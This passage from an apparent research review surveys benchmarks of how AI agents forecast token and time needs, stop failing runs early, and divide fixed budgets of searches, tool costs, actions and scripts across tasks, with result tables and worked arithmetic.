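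This rule favours narrow ranges more than a careful planner would. If an agent knows only that the remaining amount is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens, the range with the best expected score runs from about 960 to 1,500. That range scores 0.30 on average but contains the true amount only 54% of the time. A range of 550 to 1,450 contains the true amount 90% of the time but scores only 0.12 on average. Hit rates are therefore easier to interpret than scores, although the prompts ask only for a range that is as tight as possible while still containing the true amount, and do not specify how often it should be right.

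The researchers tested five models in four environments. Three have an internal budget of tokens: Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets; Search-R1, where it answers questions that need several searches; and SWE-bench. The fourth, Warehouse, has an external budget that combines money, time and warehouse space. The agent runs a simulated electronics distributor for about five months, with sales figures from a real company.

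Warehouse has no natural point of success, because more cash is always better. The researchers therefore gave each logged run a cash target and three resource limits, chosen so that half of the runs met them, which means a model that always answered "feasible" would be right half the time.

### How well the five models estimated

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved, followed by the hit rate of its ranges on successful runs.

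| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse (hit rate only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% / 30.3% | 75.8% / 23.1% | 56.2% / 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% / 22.3% | 71.1% / 36.5% | 51.6% / 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% / 23.2% | 53.9% / 20.7% | 39.1% / 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% / 44.3% | 68.0% / 21.4% | 35.2% / 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% / 6.5% | 35.2% / 0.0% | 7.0% / 10.8% | 17.3% |

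Only one of the 20 hit rates is above half. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges that missed were more often too low (optimistic) than too high. The weaker models in each environment were more optimistic. Bai and colleagues also found underestimates, though forecasts of running time can be too high.

Lin and colleagues count only the new tokens in each turn, not the history that the harness sends again, and the models' estimates were still too low. Rereading therefore cannot fully explain the low estimates. The models may be estimating for a run in which nothing goes wrong, but none of the experiments tests that explanation directly.

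Lin and colleagues describe the link between task success and estimation as weak, citing a correlation of about 0.35, but they give that figure for three different pairs of measures in different places: task success and hit rate, task success and a score for the feasible-or-impossible answers, and hit rate and that score. The figure probably refers to the last pair, since recalculating that correlation from their results table gives 0.33 across all 20 combinations.

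Task success rates are available for only 15 of the combinations. Across these, success has a correlation of 0.44 with hit rate and 0.45 with the feasibility score. Much of the link with hit rate comes from Qwen3-235B, which solved the fewest tasks in all three environments. Without it, that correlation falls to about −0.06, so among the four stronger models, the number of tasks a model solves barely predicts how good its ranges are.

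The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that failed, they still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Seeing more of the run did not always help. Gemini 3.1 Pro's feasibility score on Sokoban was 21.9 points higher across all turns than on the first turn, while Qwen3-235B's score on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

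In Warehouse, linear extrapolation often predicted spending about as accurately as the middle of the models' predicted ranges. Extrapolation assumes that each remaining turn will use as much as the average turn so far. If a company has spent $200,000 in four of eleven turns, extrapolation predicts that it will spend another $350,000. The models usually did better for warehouse space, especially early on. The researchers made this comparison only for Warehouse, where the number of turns is fixed in advance. A coding agent does not know how many turns it will need, so it would have to estimate that before extrapolating.

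These results probably understate what current models can do. The five models are no longer the newest, and the researchers ran them with little or no extended reasoning and a limit of 800 tokens per answer.

### Stopping a run early

Even a poor estimate is useful if it stops runs that are going to fail. Lin and colleagues tried ending a run the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The false-abort rate in the table is the share of checks at which a model gave up on a run that went on to succeed.

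| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False-abort rate | False aborts that came from Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% | 176 of 183 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% | 61 of 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% | 69 of 76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% | 189 of 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% | 50 of 50 |

Averages over the four environments hide large differences. Warehouse produced 97% of the false aborts and the largest savings, up to 91% of the tokens in failed runs. The researchers chose Warehouse's even split between success and failure, so neither figure shows what a real company would see. On SWE-bench, the rule produced no false aborts but stopped only 44 of the 125 failed runs. In Search-R1, it saved almost nothing for most models because the runs were too short.

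A rate per check also understates the risk to a whole run, because one false abort is enough to end the run. In Warehouse, the researchers checked each run ten times, so GPT-5.2's 176 false aborts must have come from at least 18 (28%) of the 64 runs that could succeed.

These savings don't include the cost of the checks. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested its own method counting both that cost and the successes lost by stopping runs early. It divided the total cost of the runs and checks by the number of runs that still succeeded. This is the same cost per success as before, with the cost of monitoring added to c and false aborts subtracted from p.

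The study compared large language models with a monitor built from small 7-billion-parameter models trained on logs of finished runs. Every monitor read the agent's last three actions and their results at step five and every three steps after that. On SWE-bench Verified, using any of the six large models as a monitor raised the cost per success, by between 8% and 117%. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling failing runs from successful ones and stopped 32% of the failures, but its checks cost $127 and raised the cost per success by 35%. The small monitor's checks cost $0.44. It lowered the cost per success by 4.5% when GPT-5.6 Luna was the agent and made almost no difference when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was.

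On part of SWE-bench Pro, a more expensive set of tasks, the small monitor reduced the cost per success by 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. That may suit a company that has more tasks than money and can move on to the next one, but it would not suit someone who needs a particular fault repaired.

### What replaying logged runs leaves untested

Lin and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues all draw their stopping results from runs that had already finished. Replaying a run lets them ask many questions about it without disturbing the agent's work, but the agent never acts on its own forecast. An agent that expected to run short might read fewer files, switch to a plan that uses fewer tokens or ask for a larger budget. Any of these would change how much it needed, so the logged amount would no longer be the right answer.

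Each log also records only one of the ways a run could have gone. Suppose that from a certain turn an agent would need 100,000 more tokens half the time and 200,000 the other half. A model that answers "100,000 to 200,000" has given the correct range, but the scoring rule gives that answer zero if the logged run needed 100,000. The same problem affects "impossible", because a run that failed might have succeeded on another try from the same point. A model that judged it still feasible may have been right about the odds.

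In a replay, the researchers also decide when to ask for an estimate. A working agent would have to notice for itself that its budget might not be enough, and each estimate would use up some of that budget. For this reason, Lin and colleagues kept estimation separate and left forecasting during a live run to future work. GPT-5.4 used 166,000 tokens on estimates in the TokenCast replay, which suggests that whether forecasting is worthwhile may depend on how many tokens it uses.

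Researchers could restart an agent several times from the same logged turn rather than rely on a single outcome. This would give them a spread of remaining token use and a chance of success to compare with the agent's predicted range, but it would require several more runs for each turn they tested. To learn whether the forecasts improve decisions, they would have to let some agents see and act on their own estimates, give others the same budget without estimates, and compare how many tasks each group finished.

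## Staying within a budget on one task and across several

Even if an agent knows roughly what a task will use, a fixed budget forces it to decide at every call whether to spend now or save the money for something more useful. This decision is easiest to study when every call costs the same, because the remaining budget then buys an exact number of calls.

### Deciding which questions deserve a search

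Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked models to write a paragraph on each of 500 people, places, products and other entities from real chat logs. The models could search the web first, with a budget of $10,000 for the whole list. The researchers varied the price of a search from nothing to $10,000.

Every prompt gave the price, the total budget, the number of questions answered so far and the number of searches made. In the explicit version, the prompt also stated how many searches the agent could still afford. In the implicit version, the model had to work this out for itself:

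calls remaining = (total budget − price × calls made) / price

Suppose a search costs $50, so the budget covers 200 searches. After 120 questions and 90 searches, the agent has spent $4,500. It can afford 110 more searches for the remaining 380 questions. So far it has searched on 75% of the questions, but from now on it can search on only 29%. If it keeps searching at the same rate, it will run out of money after about 147 more questions and have to answer the last 233 from memory.

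The arithmetic is easy, but in the implicit version all the models failed to regulate their searches. In the explicit version, most of them searched less as the price rose but still regularly exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 27B and another version of Qwen3-30B often overspent even when a search cost more than $50, and Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 reacted only weakly to the price.

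The harness counted the models' searches but did not block any, so the models could overspend. Difficulty with arithmetic can explain only part of the result. An agent that reads how many searches it has left and still makes too many has failed to act on the answer, which is the last step of the sufficiency judgement. A budget tracker, which automatically adds the remaining amount to the prompt, may therefore help but not be enough.

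An agent can also stay within the limit and still use its searches poorly, because a search does not always improve an answer. Wu and colleagues scored each answer by the share of its claims that were correct. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.61 without searching and 0.76 when it searched every time. If it had searched only where this improved the answer, it would have averaged 0.81 with 61% as many searches. When asked about "Sky Blue", it described the colour and scored 1 without searching, but with a search it wrote mainly about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, and scored 0.58.

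A budget of K searches is best used on the K questions where a search helps most. Wu and colleagues compared this ideal with the first K searches each model chose to make. The match was weak and got worse as K grew. But the ideal requires seeing all 500 questions in advance and knowing how each answer would score with and without a search. The models saw one question at a time, with no information about whether there would be harder ones to save searches for.

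The researchers also trained a small classifier on each open model's internal activations to predict which questions the model would answer badly without help. They then gave the available searches to the questions with the greatest predicted need. With enough searches for 40% of the questions, this raised Gemma's average score from 0.67 to 0.71 and left GPT-OSS-120B's at 0.72. Some of the gain may come from ranking all the questions before allocating any searches, whereas the model's own searches were counted in order until the budget ran out. Classifiers trained to predict how much a search would help were less reliable. That benefit depends on what the search returns, and therefore on the tool as well as the model.

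### Finding the cheapest plan

When several tools can do the same work, an agent can spend less of its budget by choosing a cheaper plan. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with travel-planning tasks that follow a fixed chain of steps. Each step has its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25 units. Combined tools carry out several consecutive steps and cost a little more or less than the separate tools would together.

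For example, suppose three steps cost 20, 18 and 22 units. One combined tool does the first two steps for 35, and another does the last two for 43. Using a separate tool for each step costs 60, combining the first two steps costs 57, and combining the last two costs 63. The agent has to compare whole plans, and the number of plans grows quickly with the number of steps. If every run of consecutive steps except the full task has its own tool, there are 15 ways to do a five-step task and 127 ways to do an eight-step task.

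The table gives results for some of the ten models on five-step tasks. The last column shows how often a model called exactly the tools in the cheapest plan.

| Model | Returned the right answer | Followed the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o completed about as many tasks as GPT-5 but rarely found the cheapest way to do them, so checking only the answers would not reveal the difference in cost. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5 followed the cheapest plan less than 75% of the time.

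The researchers also changed the prices while the agent was working. This lowered GPT-5's rate by around 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 followed the cheapest plan only 34.9% of the time. Banning a tool altered the best plan more than changing the prices did, but it hurt performance less. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the agent received a message when a tool was banned but had to notice price changes itself.

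These figures come from November 2025, and newer models may do better. The scoring is also strict, since a plan that costs one unit more than the cheapest counts as a complete failure. And because the tasks set no spending limit, a model could find the cheapest plan every time without judging whether a budget would cover it.

### Why equal shares can fail

The choice becomes harder when several tasks share a budget, because units spent on one task are unavailable for the others. Suppose four tasks need 2, 3, 5 and 8 units, and the agent has 10. An equal split gives each task 2.5 units, which is enough only for the smallest, and the 7.5 units spent on the other three produce nothing. If the agent instead spends 2, 3 and 5 units on the three smaller tasks and skips the largest, it finishes three tasks.

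Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who has to choose the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. Let cᵢ be the cost of task i and vᵢ its value, and let xᵢ be 1 if the agent attempts the task and 0 if it does not. With a budget B, the agent should

maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

If all the tasks are equally valuable, the agent can start with the ones that need the fewest units. That rule can fail when their values differ. For example, if the 8-unit task is worth five times as much as each of the others, the agent should do that task and the 2-unit task.

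An agent usually has to estimate how many units each task needs, and a small error can leave a task unfinished. If the 5-unit task turns out to need 6 units, the agent uses its last 5 units on work it cannot finish. But if it kept even one unit in reserve, it would have to leave the 5-unit task out of its plan and would finish only two tasks.

### Six problems with one allowance

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can divide a budget among six problems. Each set contained three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without labels. Mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning each had 50 sets.

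The researchers first measured how much each model used on a set without a limit, then gave it a budget of 20% or 80% of that amount. In one setting, the model answered without tools and the budget was in output tokens. In the other, it worked as an agent and the budget was a number of actions, such as running a program or a test. Writing down an answer did not count toward the budget. The harness showed the agent how many actions it had used and how many remained.

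To find out how well the model could have done, the researchers ran each problem separately at five budget levels, five times at each level. A problem solved in two of the five runs counted as 0.4 of a correct answer at that level. They then looked for the combination of levels with the highest expected number of correct answers within the shared budget. Each of the six problems in a set could be run at one of the five levels or skipped, so they checked all 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations for each set. Researchers call this benchmark an oracle because it uses information that the agent did not have.

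The oracle scored higher than the model in 71 of 72 comparisons, which covered every combination of six models, three subjects, two budgets, and settings with and without tools. The scores were equal in the remaining case, Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools and the 20% budget. The table shows the average number of problems solved out of six, with tools and the 80% budget. Each cell lists the model's own result first, then the oracle's.

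| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.85 / 5.02 | 4.52 / 5.08 | 5.12 / 5.34 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.96 / 5.34 | 4.72 / 5.46 | 4.80 / 5.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.40 / 5.32 | 4.80 / 5.53 | 4.72 / 5.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.48 / 5.40 | 4.10 / 5.53 | 4.12 / 5.14 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.16 / 5.12 | 4.06 / 5.06 | 4.06 / 5.04 |
| Hy-3 | 1.56 / 4.16 | 1.38 / 3.56 | 0.80 / 4.32 |

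Without tools, the models tended to use their budget on problems in the order they appeared. Every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was random. With the 20% budget, the models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 17%.

With tools, the agents could try a problem, check their progress and move on, but they often stuck to their original approach. Human annotators found no run in which GPT-5.5 or Hy-3 substantially changed its strategy based on what it had learned. The other four models did so in 38% to 63% of runs.

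The annotators also looked at problems that the oracle would have spent budget on but the agent missed. With the 20% budget, four of the six models most often missed these problems because they had spent the budget on others. With the 80% budget, four models most often gave up after making some progress, even though they had solved the same problems when given each one by itself.

Wang and colleagues tried to improve results by requiring the agent to take one step that counted against the budget on every problem before taking a second on any of them. They tested this rule on three models with tools and the 20% budget. It helped all three in programming, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 problems solved to 4.10, but in abstract reasoning Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers suggest that a quick test of a program shows whether more work is likely to help, while a quick look at an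 abstract puzzle may use up an action and reveal little.

### What an oracle with hindsight can show

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why the models missed problems, since the oracle counts only problems that the same model had solved on its own. The longer prompt also explains little of the gap. When the researchers showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve just one, the models did 1.1 percentage points worse on average than when they saw that problem alone.

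But the oracle does not show that an agent could have found the better allocation in advance. An agent often has to start on a problem to learn how hard it is, so it will use some of its budget on problems that it later drops, while the oracle gets this information without using any budget.

Chance also raises the oracle's score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at every budget level. With five runs at each of five levels, the highest of the five success rates will average about 75%. An oracle with enough budget for any level will pick that one and count the problem as 0.75 of a correct answer, although the true figure is 0.5. This could account for some of the smaller gaps in the table, such as the one between 4.85 and 5.02, but hardly for Hy-3's. Two other features of the method tend to lower the oracle's score. It can choose only from five levels, and the full amount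 of the chosen level counts against its budget even if the run used less.

The oracle's scores with the 20% budget are also hard to reconcile with the description of the method. Under the paper's formula, the lowest level takes 5% of what the model uses on a whole set, so a 20% budget should cover at most four problems. Yet several scores are above four, including one of 5.28. Rounding might explain this when the budget is a handful of actions, but one of the scores with a token budget is also too high, at 4.30. The researchers may have set the levels differently from how they describe them. The results with the 80% budget do not have this problem, and the oracle did better in all 36 cases with that budget.

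Splitting the budget equally sometimes worked better than letting the model divide it. Without tools and with the 80% budget, the equal split did better for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, or four according to its main text. The comparison favors the equal split because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 separate runs reached the right answer within a sixth of the budget. With the 20% budget, an equal split gave GPT-5.5 47 tokens for each programming problem and 6 for each abstract puzzle, and the equal split solved almost nothing.

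### Planning the whole budget in advance

An agent sometimes has to divide a budget before any work starts, for example when it hands parts of a job to other agents. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) gave models 30 problems at a time and a token budget. In most of the reported results, the budget was half of what the model had used to attempt all 30. The model had to write a single plan listing which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each.

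The researchers scored every plan in two ways. With advisory allocations, the model worked on each problem until it finished, and the run stopped at the first problem that needed more tokens than remained in the total budget. With enforced allocations, the harness cut the model off once it had used the tokens the model had allocated to that problem. An unfinished problem scored nothing, and the full allocation counted against the budget even if the model used less.

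Suppose a model allocates 4,500 tokens to a problem that takes 5,000. If the allocation is advisory, the model solves the problem and has 500 fewer tokens than planned for the remaining problems. If it is enforced, the model uses all 4,500 tokens without reaching an answer. Allocating 8,000 would prevent this, but the 3,000 unused tokens would not return to the budget.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta measured the quality of a plan as

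efficiency = (solved by the plan − solved by a random plan) / (solved by the best plan − solved by a random plan)

If a random plan solves 8 problems and the best possible plan solves 14, a plan that solves 11 has an efficiency of 0.5, and one that solves 5 has an efficiency of −0.5. The table shows the average efficiency for two models with half of the full budget, with and without extended reasoning.

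| Model | Advisory | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, standard | 0.53 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K2.5, extended reasoning | 0.46 | −0.71 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, standard | 0.38 | −0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, extended reasoning | 0.33 | −0.48 |

Most of the 30 combinations of model and reasoning mode had negative efficiency when the researchers enforced the allocations, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning stayed above zero in all four subjects. Models could often pick out problems worth attempting, but they allowed too few tokens to finish them. This fits the low forecasts that Lin and colleagues found.

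The researchers let the random plans run without a limit on each problem, even when they enforced the limits in the model's plan. A negative score therefore does not mean that the model's allocations were worse than random ones. The drop in score when the model's limits change from advisory to enforced is more informative than the sign of the enforced score.

In a separate test, the researchers told three models to solve each problem within a token limit the model had set for itself, but did not cut off answers that ran over. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its limit on 36.6% of the problems, GLM 5.1 on 16.0% and Kimi K2.5 on 6.0%. The test does not show whether these rates were low because the limits were unrealistic or because the models cannot control the length of their answers. All three models still became more accurate, by 2 to 8 percentage points. On competition mathematics, GLM 5.1's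 accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. Being told to be brief apparently helped the models reach an answer, even though they usually exceeded their limits.

A good plan also leaves out problems the model cannot solve with any budget. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta replaced all the problems with unsolvable ones, the best plan was to attempt nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out about three-quarters of the problems. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B left out fewer than 8% and would have wasted the budget on the rest.

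Agents in TRIAGE cannot change their plans as they learn more, so an agent that replans well could do better than these scores suggest. Each problem's token use and result also come from a single run, which is a weak basis for judging a forecast because token use varies so much.

### The same choice with coloured balls and with scripts

An agent can also save effort by writing a script once and reusing it whenever the same kind of problem comes up, but only if the problem recurs often enough. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models consider how often problems recur when they can write only a few scripts.

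The simplest version has no scripts. The model is shown 60 coloured balls, one at a time, and is told there are eight colours but not how common each one is. It can keep up to three colours. When it keeps a colour, it earns a point for that ball and for every later ball of the same colour. If it passes, it earns nothing for that ball but can still keep the colour later. Three of the colours are common and make up 85% of the balls on average, and the other five are rare. At least one of the first three balls is always a rare colour.

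Waiting for a colour to appear a second time loses one point, while keeping a rare colour fills a place that could have earned about 15. Over many sequences generated this way, keeping each new colour at once would earn an average of 34.6 points, and waiting for a second appearance would earn 43.0. Each model played 24 such sequences.

The researchers then presented the same 24 sequences in three other forms. In each of them, mathematical problems replaced the balls, and eight types of problem replaced the eight colours:

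- In the version without code, the model claims a type of problem by calling a tool, and does not have to solve anything.
- In the version with code, it has to write a program to claim a type, but it gets the points whether or not the program works.
- In the full version, it writes scripts that the harness runs on later problems, and it earns points only for correct answers.

The table shows first-sight commitment, which is the share of a model's keep or claim choices that it made the first time it saw that colour or type.

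| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Code required | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

The models usually waited for evidence that a colour was common in the task with balls, but in the task with scripts they almost always wrote a script for the first problem of a new type and soon used up their budget. In one sequence, Claude Opus 4.8 didn't mention its script budget until it was about to write its last script.

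GPT-5.4-mini's 88% is based on only about 25 scripts, because the model wrote none in 13 of the 24 sequences. The other three models each wrote between 53 and 72 scripts.

Committing at first sight is not an obvious mistake. The agent isn't told that some types are much more common than others. If it treated every possible mix of the eight types as equally likely, it would expect 37.0 points from waiting and 36.7 from committing at once. The stronger evidence is that the same model behaved so differently when it had to write code, given the same sequences and the same information about how common each type was.

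The change in behaviour was also larger than the loss of points it caused. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 37.5 points out of a possible 49.7 with balls, and 32.7 when it had to write code.

### Whether the models respond to the price

Wang and Xu also charged Claude Haiku 4.5 a fee for each colour or type it claimed. When the fee was 24 points, the best policy was to claim almost nothing, because hardly any type appeared often enough to be worth the fee.

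In the ball game, the fee made the model more cautious about new colours. The chance that it would keep one at first sight fell from 23% without the fee to 6% with it. When the model had to write code, the chance stayed at 97% or more. It spent far too much in both versions, losing an average of 33.4 points with balls and 38.5 with code, when it could have avoided any loss by claiming nothing. In the ball game, it reacted to the fee mainly by waiting longer, and did not conclude that it should keep its points.

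### Training a model to wait

The researchers next tried to teach the skill to a weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which committed at first sight 74% of the time even in the ball game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the choices that earn more points. The model trained on the ball game for 20 rounds, with 25 new sequences in each. During training, a second network helped evaluate the model's choices. This network received information about how common each colour was, but the model itself did not.

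| Version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls | 74% | 6% |
| Coins, arrows or potions | 65% | 3% |
| Problems, no code | 62% | 69% |
| Code required | 76% | 67% |
| Working scripts | 91% | 95% |

The model learned to wait, and it waited with coins, arrows and potions as well as balls. With mathematical problems, it committed early again. None of the differences in the last three rows is statistically reliable.

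This was one training run on a fairly small model, which often failed to make a valid choice in the two middle versions on the framing scale. When it had to write code, it gave no usable response on 46% of its turns before training and 73% afterwards. In this run, practice with balls did not carry over to scripts. A model that practised on several kinds of task, including scripts, might learn a more general rule, but Wang and Xu did not test this.

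### Missing or unused

Wang and Xu argue that the larger models can allocate a budget but do not do so when they write scripts. The best evidence is a comparison of two versions that use the same problems, one with code and one without. When Claude Opus 4.8 only had to claim a type, it never committed at first sight, so it could evidently recognise the types, track how often they appeared and wait. When it also had to write a program, it committed at first sight 92% of the time.

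The trained Qwen model lost the skill as soon as mathematical problems replaced the balls, before it had to write any code. The larger models handled that change without difficulty. Qwen's failure is better evidence that it had learned a narrow rule than that it had a general ability it was not using.

The explanation for the larger models is less certain. Wang and Xu suspect that developers train models on unrelated coding problems, so a script written for one never helps with the next, but they did not test this. The models may also treat skipping a problem as a failure to do what the user asked, whereas passing on a coloured ball is a normal move in a game. Both GPT models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and they might have kept track of the budget with it on.

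The failure could also count as a missing ability, because an agent at work has to notice for itself that it faces a choice about a limited budget, without having the task described as a ball game. Claude Haiku 4.5's losses in the ball game with a fee suggest that its skill was incomplete even in that setting.

If a model already has the ability, a developer may be able to bring it out by changing the harness. Wang and Xu suggest letting one agent decide which types of problem are worth a script and having another agent write it. The first agent would then be doing the version of the task without code, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol always waited. Wang and Xu have not yet tried this with working scripts.

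## Judging run time, latency and deadlines

Unlike a budget of tokens or calls, the time before a deadline runs down even when the agent does nothing. To judge whether it has enough time, an agent has to know how much is left and how long the rest of the work will take, but a language model cannot measure either directly.

### Why time is harder to track than tokens

A model has no internal clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that a model learns from its training data how long tasks take people and can get the current time from a harness, but cannot observe its own speed or the time that passes while it writes. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on consumer hardware, and the model cannot infer from the text which applies.

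Tools add delays that a token count leaves out. *Timely Machine* (2026), which also trains models to work within time limits, compares the time a tool takes with the time the model takes to write. Suppose an agent has ten minutes and writes for 10 seconds before each call. If a call takes 50 seconds, the agent can make 10 calls, and halving its writing time doesn't leave enough time for an eleventh. If a call takes 2 seconds, it can make 50 calls, and halving its writing time leaves enough time for 35 more. The agent should therefore plan each call carefully when the tool is slow, but may do better to write less and call more often when the tool is fast. Because the agent can't know in advance how long calls will take, a token limit is a poor substitute for a time limit.

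Researchers have tested whether agents can forecast how long a task will take, recall how long it took, and work for as long as the user specifies. An agent with a deadline needs the forecast most, but it must also know how much time it has already used. An agent can be good at one of these skills and bad at another.

### Forecasts for tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a document, most of which took between 1 and 90 seconds. Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would need.

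| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The overestimate of four to seven times reported in the paper's abstract applies only to the two OpenAI models. The typical estimates of the two small open models were too low. OLMo3-7B's error depended on task difficulty, with estimates 1.8 times the actual time on easy tasks and 0.4 times on very hard ones.

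GPT-5's estimates were closer to the truth when it reasoned more. Its median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 7.8 with minimal reasoning to 3.8 with high effort. Garikaparthi attributes this to longer running times, which came closer to the model's overestimates, so the model apparently didn't get better at estimating.

The models could nearly always tell which of two random tasks would take longer, since one often took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 harder pairs, they were right 46% to 58% of the time. In 11 of those pairs, the task that looked more difficult finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two right. This suggests that GPT-5 relies on how difficult a task looks. But Garikaparthi chose these pairs because judging by apparent difficulty gives the wrong answer on them, and in four of them the two times differed by less than a second.

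A smaller test used six tasks with several steps and tools. GPT-5 finished each one in 41 to 75 seconds, but had forecast 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o's forecasts were far too high for two tasks that took 8 and 12 seconds, but too low for three of the other four, which all ended after about ten minutes (609 to 616 seconds). Because those four times are so close, a time limit may have stopped the runs. If so, the three low forecasts were even further off than they appear.

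### Forecasts for longer tasks

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office work and AI research. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the company's Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in its Codex harness. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

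The table gives the typical factor by which forecasts missed. For a task that takes 10 minutes, forecasts of 5 and 20 minutes both miss by a factor of 2. The researchers averaged these factors with a geometric mean.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× |
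| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× |

Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time on average, for both short and long tasks, so a harness could remove part of the error by dividing them by three. Without that correction, Sol might forecast 18 minutes for a six-minute task and turn it down when it had ten minutes. Fable's forecasts were only 1.3 times the actual time on average and Astra's 1.4 times, so a similar correction would help them little. About a third of their forecasts were too low, and an agent that relied on those could start work it didn't have time to finish.

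Forecasts can also be right on average without reflecting how long each task takes. In an earlier experiment, agents had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Both models guessed about an hour and a half for most programs, which happened to be close to the average time Opus took. Opus's closer average therefore doesn't show that it was the better forecaster.

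### Why time forecasts run high and token forecasts run low

These overestimates seem to conflict with the optimism about tokens that Lin and colleagues found. The studies differ in their questions, the timing of those questions and the models tested.

| Study | What the models estimated | When | Models | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Tokens still needed | At each turn of a logged run | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and three others | Too low |
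| Bai and colleagues | Tokens for the whole task | Before the task | Eight, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too low |
| Garikaparthi | Seconds for the whole task | Before the task | GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models | Too high for the OpenAI models, too low for the others |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Minutes for the whole task | Before the task | Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Too high |

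The estimates may have differed because the tasks were very different. Bai and colleagues used software repairs that could take millions of tokens, while Garikaparthi used tasks that took seconds. The timing of the question can't fully explain the difference, because Bai and colleagues also asked before the task and got low estimates. The choice of models can't fully explain it either, because GPT-5 guessed too low for tokens and too high for seconds.

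The two errors are also compatible, because a time forecast depends on speed as well as length. Fable wrote about 80 tokens a second in some of the AgentTime runs. At that speed, 48,000 tokens take ten minutes. A model that expected to write only 24,000 tokens, but at 20 tokens a second, would forecast 20 minutes, so its token estimate would be half the actual number and its time estimate twice the actual time.

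Models may underestimate their speed because their training data mostly records how long people take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would need, Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long as those it gave for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Their estimates therefore allow for some difference in speed, but the allowance may be too small. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same models to estimate both tokens and minutes for the same tasks, which none of the four studies did.

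### Recalling how long a run took

Models are also poor at estimating how long they have just worked when they have no information about time. In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-4o's estimates averaged 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. After ten-minute agent runs, its estimate was "30 seconds".

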